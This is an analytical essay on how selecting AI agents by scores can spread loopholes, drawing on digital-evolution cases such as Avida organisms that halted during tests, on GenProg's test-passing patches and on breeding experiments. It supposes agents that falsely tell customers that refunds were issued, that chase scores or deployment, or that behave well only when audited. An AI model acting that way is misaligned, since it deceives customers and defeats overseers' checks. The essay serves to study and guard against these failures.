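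Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is "probably true, and not without risk". He adds that it was true of all domestication until recently. Breeders, for example, selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genetics. That record is reassuring about aggression, which owners could easily observe, but less so about hidden traits. Boudry and Friederich note in their own paper that crop breeders often ended up with poisonous potatoes when a dormant gene became active again.

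The two sides disagree more sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptiveness, whether evolved or trained, gives an AI system leverage over people, which it could use to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry argues that apparent deception in current language models is mostly skill at continuing a story, learned from text by people who do deceive. He also argues that AI companies retrain models that behave this way, so the behaviour lowers a model's chances of having successors.

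Boudry also argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. He writes that a deployed language model's future spread, by contrast, does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems don't face survival pressures.

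This is wrong for agents that a company promotes and retires. The company's routine acts on whole configurations, which spread according to their scores. Suppose an agent tells customers that a refund is on its way when it hasn't issued one. If those customers stop writing, the agent closes more tickets and the routine copies it. The false statement helps that configuration spread, even if the underlying model has no interest in whether it does. A badly chosen score can therefore meet all the conditions Boudry sets for a properly Darwinian account: deceptive agents must outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness must be heritable and useful in the actual selection environment.

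The two sides also disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted, or exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say it allows a transition to uncontrolled evolution. They had also named the Darwin Gödel Machine, a set of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step in that direction. Boudry points out that people chose its benchmarks. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some will probably get loose eventually. He expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

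Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They want regulators to act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, which include the collapse of human society. Boudry responds that precaution can also do harm, as when several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots although COVID itself caused far more of them. This disagreement matters a great deal for laws on self-replicating systems, but much less for a company deciding whether to read some of its agents' conversations, which would be worth doing on either view.

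It can be hard to tell which scenario a real system belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They suggest checking for five properties: whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts or memories persist in heritable form, whether anything modifies them, whether rewards or benchmarks select among the results, and whether the agents can act on the outside world. The customer-service company's agents have the last four. They can't start copies of themselves, but a script does it for them every month. This is still the breeder scenario because people could stop the script at any time, but it differs from the one Boudry and Friederich describe because nobody examines the agents being selected.

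### Motives that fit the same record

Judging agents by their behaviour creates another problem, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, describes an AI system as a set of internal patterns that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that the selection process rewards. The process acts only on behaviour, so it can't favour one pattern over another when both lead to the same rewarded actions.

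Three agents could each close 900 tickets in a month while one is disposed to solve customers' problems, one to get a high score and one to stay deployed. On ordinary tickets all three would act the same way, because closing a ticket usually requires solving the problem, and agents that close tickets score well and stay deployed. Even after a year of identical records, the company would have no reason to prefer any of them.

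Agents with different aims may behave differently when they can score well by closing a ticket without checking the fix. An agent disposed to solve problems keeps the ticket open until it has checked. An agent that pursues the score closes it immediately. An agent that pursues deployment also closes it immediately, unless it has reason to think that someone is checking and would retire it, in which case it checks the fix first. An audit that the agents can recognise would therefore expose the score-seeker more readily than the deployment-seeker.

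The second and third agents are fitness-seeking, meaning they aim at whatever gets an agent kept and copied, or at something closely tied to it such as the score, and do the job only as a means to that. An agent might also want to stay deployed to pursue some further goal of its own, which researchers usually call scheming. Selection is neutral between the three agents until the loophole is available and unchecked, and then it favours the two fitness-seekers.

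The developer's training and the prompts people write, rather than selection, determine which of these patterns exists in the first place. An editor who adds the line "your performance is ranked by tickets closed" may well create a score-seeking agent, and if the line raises the count, the script will spread it. Keeping such information out of prompts removes only this one route to score-seeking.

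An agent can also exploit a loophole without a motive of this kind. The agent that lost its instruction to check the fix is not pursuing a score, and the terse agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment were not trying to save money. In the behavioral selection model, an agent with a patchwork of habits can be as fit as one with a unified desire for the score. So even if Boudry is right that people too readily credit AI systems with drives like their own, agents could still exploit loopholes.

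### Traits the breeder can't see

Most of this debate is about whether AI systems will become selfish or seek dominance. Ramsey and Tao (2026) locate the danger in something other than selfishness. At the customer-service company, calling an agent that closes tickets too early "selfish" adds little, because the customers' problems remain unsolved whether or not the label applies. The agent is selfish by Hendrycks's definition, since its habit spreads at the customers' expense, but not in the everyday sense that Boudry and Friederich use.

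Boudry largely accepts this. Müller and colleagues had asked who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC. Boudry replies that if AI manipulates people only in that sense, it merely extends "familiar worries about addiction and reward hacking". The domestication argument is thus a reason to doubt that AI will develop a drive for dominance. It does little to rule out agents exploiting loopholes, so it is not a general reassurance about human-run selection.

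The comparison with breeding is reassuring about loopholes only if the breeder can see the trait that is spreading. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters". Darwin was contrasting breeders with nature, which acts on every internal organ, but the remark also describes a limit on what breeders can achieve. A dog's owner knows when it bites, but the customer-service company sees only a number, which the loophole raises just as good work does. The company therefore selects blindly for the loophole, even though it controls every copy.

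The best reply is that organisations look at more than scores. People withdraw agents when customers complain, when managers read some of the conversations and find problems, or when refunds fail to match the accounts. Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects a system that doesn't do what people want to "soon die out". Such withdrawals do happen, and they are probably the main reason that imperfect measures don't ruin every organisation that uses them. But this kind of oversight works much better under some conditions than others.

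Aviation has most of the conditions needed for selection to favor safety. A crash is public, investigators can usually trace its cause, and the airline can't avoid the consequences. By contrast, an AI agent's failure to issue a refund may be discovered only when the customer complains to a bank, several rounds of selection later, or never. The person who receives the complaint may also have no say over which agents the selection script copies.

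Even when reviewers find bad behaviour, the result depends on which agents they retire. If they have a 10 per cent chance each month of catching any given agent that uses the loophole, and retire only the agents they catch, a small lineage that would otherwise double every month still grows by an average factor of 1.8 a month. To make it shrink, they would have to catch more than half of the offenders every month. If they instead retire every agent with the same edited prompt, a single catch is enough to remove the lineage. Once eight such agents are at work, the chance of catching at least one in a month is 57 per cent. This approach requires the company to know which agents share the edit, which is one use for the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose.

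Detecting only some unwanted behaviour also favours agents whose unwanted behaviour goes undetected. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, which favour the bacteria that resist them. This can happen on a small scale even when no agent is trying to evade detection. If a company retires agents whose customers write in twice about the same problem, it keeps those whose dissatisfied customers give up instead of writing again.

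## Loopholes found by digital evolution

In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated bodies with random changes and keeps some of the copies. It usually chooses them by their score on a fitness function, which is a formula or set of tests that the researcher writes. Some systems have no fitness function, and programs that copy themselves compete for memory or processing time. Either way, a loophole can spread without anyone trying to exploit it.

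Researchers swapped stories about such loopholes for decades but seldom published them, because a loophole usually spoiled the experiment. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 preprint that became a journal article in 2020. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, with the submitters as co-authors. They sorted the anecdotes into four categories: fitness functions that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, bugs that evolution exposed, valid solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resembled living things. Most of the loopholes are in the first two categories. The third includes a digital organism that could not sense the end of a trail but evolved a step counter that let it stop exactly there.

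The collection can't show how often loopholes occur, because its organisers asked for surprises and picked what they call a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody counted the runs that went as planned. Their impression as practitioners is that a mismatch between the intended and the actual target is probably the most common surprise in the field.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. A population typically had 300 creatures, and the best-scoring fifth survived each generation. On land, a creature's score was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims wanted the creatures to walk or crawl, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some kept moving by somersaulting. Falling is a much simpler way to gain speed than walking because it requires no coordination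 between limbs.

Sims still scored creatures by speed but changed the start of the test. The simulator now ran each creature without friction or muscle forces until it had settled as low as it would go, and then began to measure. Later populations included creatures that crawled, hopped and moved like inchworms.

Peter Krcah had more trouble with jumping. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also an occasional tall tower that never moved. To rule out the towers, Krcah switched to the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched them and saw that they were somersaulting. Each had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. It kicked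 its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, its lowest block, high into the air.

### Errors in the simulator

In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes on the cable that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop, and the score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the equipment and the pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

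The evolved programs worked by applying enormous force. The simulator could not store such large numbers, so the values rolled over to zero and it recorded no stress. Feldt found the error because the results were suspiciously good, and later proposed using evolution to test software.

Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a bug that was harder to foresee when they evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator calculated movement in longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with only a few cells evolved, and during each long step their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells out with a force that had no physical source, which made the robots vibrate rapidly along the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, recalculated the steps and added damping wherever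 a robot touched the floor.

Both simulators worked well for ordinary designs, but that is not enough when the results determine which designs are copied. If a simulator scores 999 designs in 1,000 accurately and mistakenly gives the other one a perfect score, most of the next generation will descend from that one.

### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. A changed program's fitness is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Adding more tests led to a better repair.

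Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described several other cases in a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). The first trials included a web server with a security hole in the function that accepts data from visitors. None of the five tests used that function, and GenProg removed it. When a sixth test that used the function was added, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. Weimer suggests asking of every test whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it.

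In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file and printed nothing. With no file to compare against, the tests gave a perfect score to that candidate and all the others.

Studies of program repair also count failures and successes, which most of the anecdotes don't. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct repairs for two of those 55. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 only deleted some of the program's functionality. A later study, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), found that 11 of 84 patches that passed the tests were correct.

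After Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts and added tests that exposed the wrong patches, GenProg produced no patches when they reran it on those defects. They suggest that either its search space contained no correct repairs or its search could not find them efficiently. An organisation that closes a loophole in its score may likewise find that none of its agents does well on the corrected score.

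GenProg's creators think the critics' standard is too strict. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point to a web server where GenProg closed a security hole by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they replayed 12,000 past requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. Deleting a function that nobody uses may be a reasonable emergency fix. This defence works for that server, but it depends on usage data that the tests didn't contain.

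### The organisms that stopped copying during tests

The case closest to that of an organisation checking its agents before deployment comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. He was working with Avida, a system in which the "organisms" are short lists of computer instructions that copy themselves with occasional errors. Organisms that perform certain calculations on numbers supplied by Avida receive extra processing speed, so they copy themselves faster and leave more descendants.

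Ofria was studying what happens when mutations are very frequent. Wilke, Ofria and colleagues confirmed in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) that the average copying rate of a cluster of related mutants matters more under these conditions than the rate of its fastest member. An organism that copies slowly but tolerates mutations can therefore displace a faster one whose mutants mostly fail. To study this tolerance separately, Ofria wanted to prevent the organisms from getting faster.

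Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it, and otherwise it stayed in the population. Copying rates should therefore have stayed level or fallen.

The organisms' replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. After some confusion, Ofria noticed that the test environment supplied the same numbers every time, while the numbers in the main environment varied. The organisms that had spread stopped copying themselves when they received the test's numbers, but in the main environment they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

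Ofria told the magazine Discover (2005), "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead.'" This describes the result well, but the organisms had no plan. They had no information about why some mutants disappeared, and a mutant that failed the test did not survive to change its behaviour.

Random mutation and the deletion rule are enough to produce this outcome. Most mutations that speed up copying do so whatever numbers the organism receives, so the test detects them. A few make the organism's speed depend on those numbers. For example, the mutated program might continue after some numbers and halt after others. By chance, a few of these mutants halt on the numbers used in the test. They appear slow or dead there, so the system leaves them in the population, where they copy faster than the rest.

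One such mutant can be enough. If it appears in a population of 10,000 and its line leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the others, that line will make up half the population after about 97 generations. Avida experiments can run for thousands of generations. The test also removes the mutant's competitors by deleting all the other fast mutants.

Once a lineage halts in the test environment, the test also no longer detects later mutations that increase the lineage's speed elsewhere, because their carriers halt too. If the system takes the parent's rate from the same test, a mutant that loses the halting response will look faster than its parent and the system will delete it, so the test preserves that response.

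Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test's numbers from the same random distribution as the main environment's, so that organisms could no longer respond to a fixed set. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The new organisms performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test. If it passed, it returned to the main environment and copied faster than its ancestors, on average.

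A single test is a weak check on behaviour that varies. An organism with a 50 per cent chance of passing would get through ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 attempts. Ofria eventually solved the problem by instead having the system track copying rates along each line of descent and delete, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

The evidence is Ofria's own account, with no published figures for the number of runs or the size of the increase. The magazine version, from thirteen years before the preprint, agrees on the main points but differs on how the organisms responded to the test, though either response would have passed. In the magazine, the organisms stop processing numbers during the test and so would lose their extra speed, whereas in the preprint they stop copying altogether.

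### Three causes and their equivalents among agents

Lehman and colleagues put the Avida case in the same category as the falling creatures. But when repairing a score, it helps to know whether the cause was a wrong target, a faulty measuring device, or a test that differs from normal operation.

When the target is wrong, the measurement is accurate but measures something other than what people want. Sims's falling creatures did reach the speeds the simulator recorded. The customer-service company's count of closed tickets has the same fault, since the agent that skips its checks does close more tickets. The company has to choose a different score, and Krcah's pole-shaped creatures are a reason to check what the new score favours before trusting it.

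A faulty measuring device is a problem even if the target is right. Feldt wanted low stress on the aircraft, but the simulator reported zero when the stress was enormous. The company's equivalent might be survey software that records an unanswered satisfaction form as five stars. Agents whose customers give up in frustration would then score well. The company could keep customer satisfaction as its target and correct the software.

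The deleted answer file is an odd case of this kind because the program that deleted it gained no advantage over its competitors, which also received perfect scores. But the tests could no longer distinguish working programs from broken ones. An agent with permission to change the records used to score it could similarly damage the evaluation of a whole department.

A wrong target and a faulty device can also occur together. Of the 55 defects that GenProg supposedly repaired, 37 had no patch that gave the right output even on the test inputs. Their patches were accepted because some test scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit. Another 16 had patches that properly passed the tests but were still wrong, because the tests did not cover everything the program needed to do.

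When a test differs from normal operation, a candidate can behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. Besides the Avida organisms, the collection includes neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune presented food and poison in strict alternation, and the evolved networks ignored the objects almost entirely and simply alternated between eating and not eating. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

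The company could run into this if it tried every new agent on 50 sample tickets and rejected those that closed tickets without checking the fix. Suppose the samples all came from dummy accounts with no previous orders, and one agent's prompt told it to take special care with new customers. That agent would check every fix during the test but might skip the check for most real customers. It would pass, close tickets quickly in service and win promotion. More realistic and varied samples would remove this difference. They would not reliably catch an agent that skips the check only some of the time, so the company would also need to examine work done in service.

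### Random mutation and deliberate edits

Companies usually have people or language models write prompt edits based on some information about what the agent is for, so the edits aren't random. For example, a human programmer asked to repair a sorting program would not suggest returning an empty list.

Program repair gives some indication of how much this matters. Prophet learns from successful human repairs and first tries the candidate patches that most resemble them. Long and Rinard (2016) report in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* that Prophet's search contained a correct patch for 19 of 69 defects. For 15 of those, the first patch to pass the tests was correct. GenProg correctly repaired one of the same 69. Prophet did better partly because it had more correct patches to choose from, but its ranking also made a large difference with no change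 to the tests.

An informed editor, however, might write a loophole that random changes would almost never produce, such as a paragraph of instructions for persuading customers to close their own tickets. Searches that use language models to propose changes have also found loopholes.

A company's fleet is also far smaller than most digital populations. One of Sims's longer runs, with a population of 300 over 100 generations, created about 24,000 new creatures. The customer-service company makes four new agents a month and would need 500 years to try as many. The smaller number offers some protection against loopholes that depend on a rare mutation or several changes in sequence, as the Avida ones may have.

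It offers much less protection where loopholes are common. In most of the programs that Long and Rinard examined, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. They also describe GenProg's search as no better than random, so picking the first candidate that passed was enough to produce its failures, without many generations of selection.

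The exception was PHP, a programming language whose test suite had about ten times as many tests as any other program in the study. Its wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by only tens to one. Allowing more kinds of change put correct patches within reach for more defects, but Prophet and a related system often repaired fewer of them. The larger search took longer to test and contained more wrong patches that could pass the tests before a correct one did. A company that gives its agents' editors more to vary, such as new tools or a longer memory, could see the same result if it keeps the old tests.

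## Side effects of selection in laboratory organisms and farm animals

Most stories about loopholes in digital evolution describe a single run, so they can't show what the population would have done without the score. Biologists who select living organisms can find out by running several populations side by side and leaving some unselected. In artificial selection, people choose which individuals breed. In experimental evolution, they put a population in new conditions and let it adapt over many generations. Many experiments combine the two.

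### Replicates and controls

More than a century ago, Émile Maupas tested whether a population of nematode worms would die out if the worms only ever fertilised themselves. The population collapsed after nearly 50 generations because a spike in temperature had damaged the worms' development and reproduction, as Teotónio, Estes and colleagues recount in *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (2017). If Maupas had kept a second population in the same place, with worms that mated with each other, it would probably have collapsed too, showing him that self-fertilisation was not to blame.

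A control is an unselected population kept in the same conditions as the selected one. A selected population may differ from its ancestors because of anything that happened in the meantime, but its differences from a control come from selection or chance. Replicate lines, which are separate populations given the same treatment, help to rule out chance. In simulations, Teotónio and colleagues found that detecting a difference from a control takes a moderate to large number of replicates, while a change from the ancestor is much easier to detect. An experiment with few lines can therefore miss a real effect of selection.

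*Microbial Experimental Evolution* (McDonald, 2019) describes a side effect of selection in twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that have lived on glucose for tens of thousands of generations. Within the first 2,000 generations, all twelve lost or damaged the genes for using another sugar, ribose. The evidence is convincing because the same change occurred in every population. The loss gives the bacteria an advantage of about 1 per cent and does them no harm, because their food contains no ribose. A line in an agent's prompt about a rare but serious problem could disappear in the same way if the problem never comes up while the company is scoring the agent.

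### Yeast sorted by brightness

Wildenberg and Murray (2014), in *Evolving a 24-hr oscillator in budding yeast*, set out to evolve yeast that would turn a gene up and down once a day, which yeast does not normally do. They put a yellow fluorescent protein under the control of a yeast gene's on-off switch, so that a cell's brightness showed how active the switch was. They also raised the mutation rate about a hundredfold. A sorting machine picked out the dimmest cells, which grew for 10 hours. It then picked out the brightest of their descendants, which grew for 14 hours before the cycle began again. The researchers kept the most extreme 6 per cent of cells at each sorting in one population and 15 per cent in another.

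After 30 days, both populations alternated between dim and bright because the cells had evolved to stick to their offspring and form clumps, which later broke up into single cells. The machine measured each clump as one object, so a clump of ten cells looked much brighter than a single cell. Changes in the gene's activity did not cause the alternation.

Wildenberg and Murray discovered this because the yeast also contained a red fluorescent protein controlled by a different gene. Red fluorescence rose and fell too, although they had not selected for it, so they looked at the cells under a microscope. Each cell's brightness had stayed constant. They took 15 clones from each population, and all 30 alternated strongly. They believe that any sufficiently bright marker would have produced clumps.

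McDonald's review describes the machine as picking the brightest cells every day, but the original procedure also required the cells to be dim at the right time. This requirement ruled out permanent clumps, but the procedure still favored temporary ones.

The mistake was in what counted as one unit. The customer-service company makes a similar mistake when it counts one unsolved problem twice because the customer wrote in again. The red protein example suggests that such mistakes can be noticed by tracking a number that the intended improvement should not change.

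### Grasshoppers and fish

Selection can change many traits at once even when the measurement is accurate. In *Transcriptomic Analysis Following Artificial Selection for Grasshopper Size*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2020) selected only for the length of the plate that covers a grasshopper's thorax. They started with 80 wild adults caught in Florida and, for 11 generations, bred the 15 per cent with the longest plates in one colony and the 15 per cent with the shortest in another. The plate grew by about 13 per cent in the first colony and shrank by about 32 per cent in the second.

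At least 16 other traits came to differ between the colonies. Some, such as body mass, are nearly the same trait as thorax length. Others are less obvious, including body colour, behaviour, the number of times a grasshopper moults, and the number and size of its eggs.

The experiment had only one colony for each direction of selection and no unselected colony, and each generation descended from between 20 and about 65 breeders. Colonies that small can come to differ by chance. Li and colleagues list chance among the possible causes of the differences, along with genes that affect several traits. Some of the 16 differences may therefore not result from selection for size.

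An experiment on medaka, a small Japanese fish, did have a line not selected for size, and the results are harder to explain. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* (Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues, 2020) describes three lines, one bred from large fish, one from small fish and one from fish of any size. The researchers chose the breeders at about 75 days old and discarded every fish that was still immature, because they could not tell the sex of immature fish by eye and didn't want to breed from fish that might never mature. This selected for early maturity in all three lines.

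After five rounds of selection, fish in the Large line averaged 20.95 mm, those in the Control line 19.80 mm and those in the Small line 19.63 mm. Selection had increased the size of fish in the Large line, but the Small line did not differ significantly from the Control line. Without the Control line, selection would have seemed to work in both directions.

Larger fish tended to mature earlier, and the two traits had a strong positive genetic correlation. The standard equations therefore predicted earlier maturity in the Large line and later maturity in the Small line, but the opposite happened. Le Rouzic and colleagues found that neither chance nor errors in their estimates could explain the mismatch.

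They also summarise how well such predictions have done in other experiments. Predictions for a single selected trait are usually good over a few generations, and predictions for correlated traits usually get at least the direction right. Results are much less consistent when selection acts on several traits at once. Many companies will select on several traits without realising it. If the customer-service company throws out any new agent that crashes or exceeds its budget in the first week, it is selecting on those traits as well as on closed tickets.

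### Choosing hens and choosing cages

Hens that share a cage may peck and even kill each other, and egg producers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to breed hens that would not need trimming. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed the daughters of each father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The cages held nine birds each, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

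The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, with most of the improvement appearing by the third generation. Annual output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen placed in a cage, mostly because hens lived about twice as long. The rate of laying rose by only about 30 per cent, from 0.52 to 0.68 eggs a day. The total mass of eggs per hen rose from 5.1 to 13.4 kg, while the weight of each egg did not change.

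Muir also kept an unselected line, but housed those hens one to a cage. Their mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1 per cent, so the selected hens survived in shared cages about as well as the unselected hens did alone. This comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages over the same years, and better care may have contributed to the decline in deaths.

In a companion paper on behaviour, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) did put unselected hens in shared cages. They compared the selected line after seven generations, the unselected line and a commercial strain, all with intact beaks. In cages of 12, the selected hens fought and threatened each other least and the commercial hens most. But in paired contests, the selected males were more aggressive than the unselected males and tended to dominate them. Selection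 had reduced conflict in the cages where it operated without making the birds less aggressive in general.

People often describe this work as a comparison between breeding from the best hens and breeding from the best cages. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which applies the lesson to researchers, warns that the most productive hens are also the nastiest, so breeding from them can lower total egg production. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, likewise say that the hen experiments compared individual and group selection from the same base population, and that individual selection made survival worse.

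The two 1996 papers provide weaker support for that version. They compare the selected hens with an unselected line and a commercial strain, and the commercial strain's aggression could reflect any part of its separate history. The papers are good evidence that choosing whole families by their results in shared cages helps, but not that choosing individual hens does harm.

Experiments on Japanese quail come closer to a direct test. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes one in which breeders restricted the birds' food and selected two lines for weight at six weeks. In one line, they considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight. Over 23 cycles, weight did not increase and deaths rose by about 0.32 per hatch. In the other line, they also counted a bird's effect on its cage mates, and weight rose by about 0.52 grams per hatch.

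Muir and colleagues used the same scoring method for two lines of quail and changed only the housing. Each cage held 16 birds, either all from one father or all from different fathers. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed cages. The method estimated each bird's genetic merit partly from its relatives' weights, and counted a dead bird as weighing nothing. An aggressive bird in a family cage therefore lowered its own family's estimates, because its victims were relatives, while one in a mixed cage lowered the estimates of other families.

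### How an individual score rewards harm to others

We can calculate how much individual selection loses through such harm from Muir and colleagues' estimates for the quail. The variance of a bird's genetic effect on its own weight was 24.6. The covariance between that effect and the bird's genetic effect on each cage mate's weight was −1.2, so birds with genes for being heavy tended to make their cage mates lighter.

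According to the equation for correlated responses, choosing the heaviest birds from randomly mixed cages changes the two effects in proportion to these numbers. Each bird in the next generation gains 24.6 units from its own genes but loses 1.2 units to each of its 15 cage mates, or 18 in total. The net gain is 6.6 units, about 27 per cent of what a breeder who ignored the cage mates would expect. If the covariance were below −1.64, choosing the heaviest birds would make the average bird lighter.

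The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose five agents take turns serving the same customers and leave notes for whichever agent replies next. An edited copy that writes no notes saves enough time to close 10 more tickets a month, but each of the other four closes 4 fewer because it has to work out what has already happened. The edited agent closes 14 more tickets than each of the others, so the script copies it. Once all five agents skip the notes, each gains 10 tickets from the time it saves but loses 16 because the other four leave no notes, and closes 6 fewer than at the start.

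This differs from an ordinary loophole because the average score falls too. A company that watches its monthly total would see the decline, but the ranking alone would still show a clear winner every month.

Such harm requires agents that affect each other's results. They might edit the same files, share a computing budget, or take tickets from a shared queue, where one agent can pick the easy ones. If each agent has its own customers, tools and budget, it can't harm the others in this way, and individual scores don't have this defect.

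Filling each team with copies of one configuration and comparing the teams' totals would resemble Muir's family cages, because a harmful habit would lower its own lineage's score. The total would still leave out harm to anyone outside the team, such as customers or another department that receives the difficult cases. Muir and colleagues warn that keeping or rejecting whole families leaves fewer families to breed from, which increases inbreeding. They calculate that selecting individual quail achieves nearly the best possible result if the group's performance makes up 20 per cent of the criterion.

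The effect occurs in plants as well as in birds that fight. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that leaf area in *Arabidopsis* responded when researchers selected groups but not when they selected individuals.

### Production, health and fertility in farm animals

Commercial breeding for output has gone on much longer than any of these experiments, and on a far larger scale. Chickens now grow almost five times as fast as they did about half a century ago. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed the harms that came with such gains in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. They concluded that when breeders drive a population towards high production, "less resources will be left to respond adequately to other demands" such as coping with stress.

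One explanation for these side effects is that an animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and what goes into milk or muscle can't also go into reproduction or fighting disease. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* adds that better feeding can ease this trade-off for a while. Once energy or nutrients run short again, further gains have to come at the expense of something else, such as disease resistance.

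Dairy cows are the best-known example. Their fertility declined while breeders concentrated on milk, and the problem was obvious by about 2000, according to a breeding textbook published by Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch knowledge platform. Breeders then gave much more weight to health and reproduction, and the textbook says breeders of all farm species have done the same. Dairy breeders could do this because farms could measure fertility, for example by the time between calves.

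Van Marle-Köster and Visser's *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (2021) reports that selection for output often harms animals' health and welfare, especially in intensive farming. Breeders had tended to neglect traits that were difficult or expensive to record, often including health. Huber (2024) reviews the anatomical and physiological changes and the diseases associated with high performance.

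These reviews looked for harm, so they can't show how often selection for production is harmless. Farms also changed their animals' housing and feed while breeders were changing the animals, so it is hard to say how much of the damage is genetic. *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production* reports an Egyptian experiment that included an unselected line for comparison. It selected hens for more or heavier eggs over four generations, keeping about 15 per cent of females and 10 per cent of males each time. Mortality averaged under 5 per cent per generation and did not differ significantly between the lines. However, four generations may be too few for harm to appear, and a hen can be in poor health without dying.

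### When the score rises without selection

The opposite mistake is to credit selection with a change that would have happened anyway. Arora, Mars Brisbin and Mikheyev (2020), in *Effects of microbial evolution dominate those of experimental host-mediated indirect selection*, tried to make fruit flies develop faster by selecting the microbes in their food. Every round began with sterilised eggs from the same inbred stock, so the flies could not evolve. They kept ten lines on each of two diets, with three vials per line. In each round, they took food from the vial whose flies had emerged earliest and used its microbes to start the line's next three vials. In ten more lines on each diet, they picked the vial at random.

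After four rounds and 10,850 flies, emergence was 7.5 hours earlier than at the start on the diet without added sugar and 12.1 hours earlier on the high-sugar diet. Emergence times had fallen just as much in the lines where the choice was random. Arora and colleagues concluded that the microbes had adapted to the food, and that this happened to speed up the flies. They point out that earlier attempts to select microbes through their hosts had no random-choice lines, so those experiments could not have detected this effect.

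The experiment could have missed a real effect of selection. On the high-sugar diet, the selected lines gained an estimated 0.85 hours per round more than the controls, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.14 hours less to 2.83 hours more. That range includes a difference as large as the controls' own gain of 2.59 hours per round. Choosing one vial out of three for four rounds is also fairly weak selection.

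Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive laboratory evolution enhances cell yield and lipid production of Chlorella sorokiniana*, got a similar result with a single-celled alga that might be useful for making fuel. They ran 32 lines of 12 flasks each, at two temperatures. Every two weeks they started new flasks from six of the 12. Depending on the line, they chose the six with the most cells, chose the six with the most lipid (the oily material that would become fuel), alternated between these two criteria, or chose six at random. The table gives the average change from the ancestral strain after 12 transfers.

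| Temperature and trait | Flasks chosen at random | Flasks chosen for that trait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C, number of cells | +82% | +86% |
| 25 °C, total lipid | +235% | +348% |
| 15 °C, number of cells | +80% | +58% |
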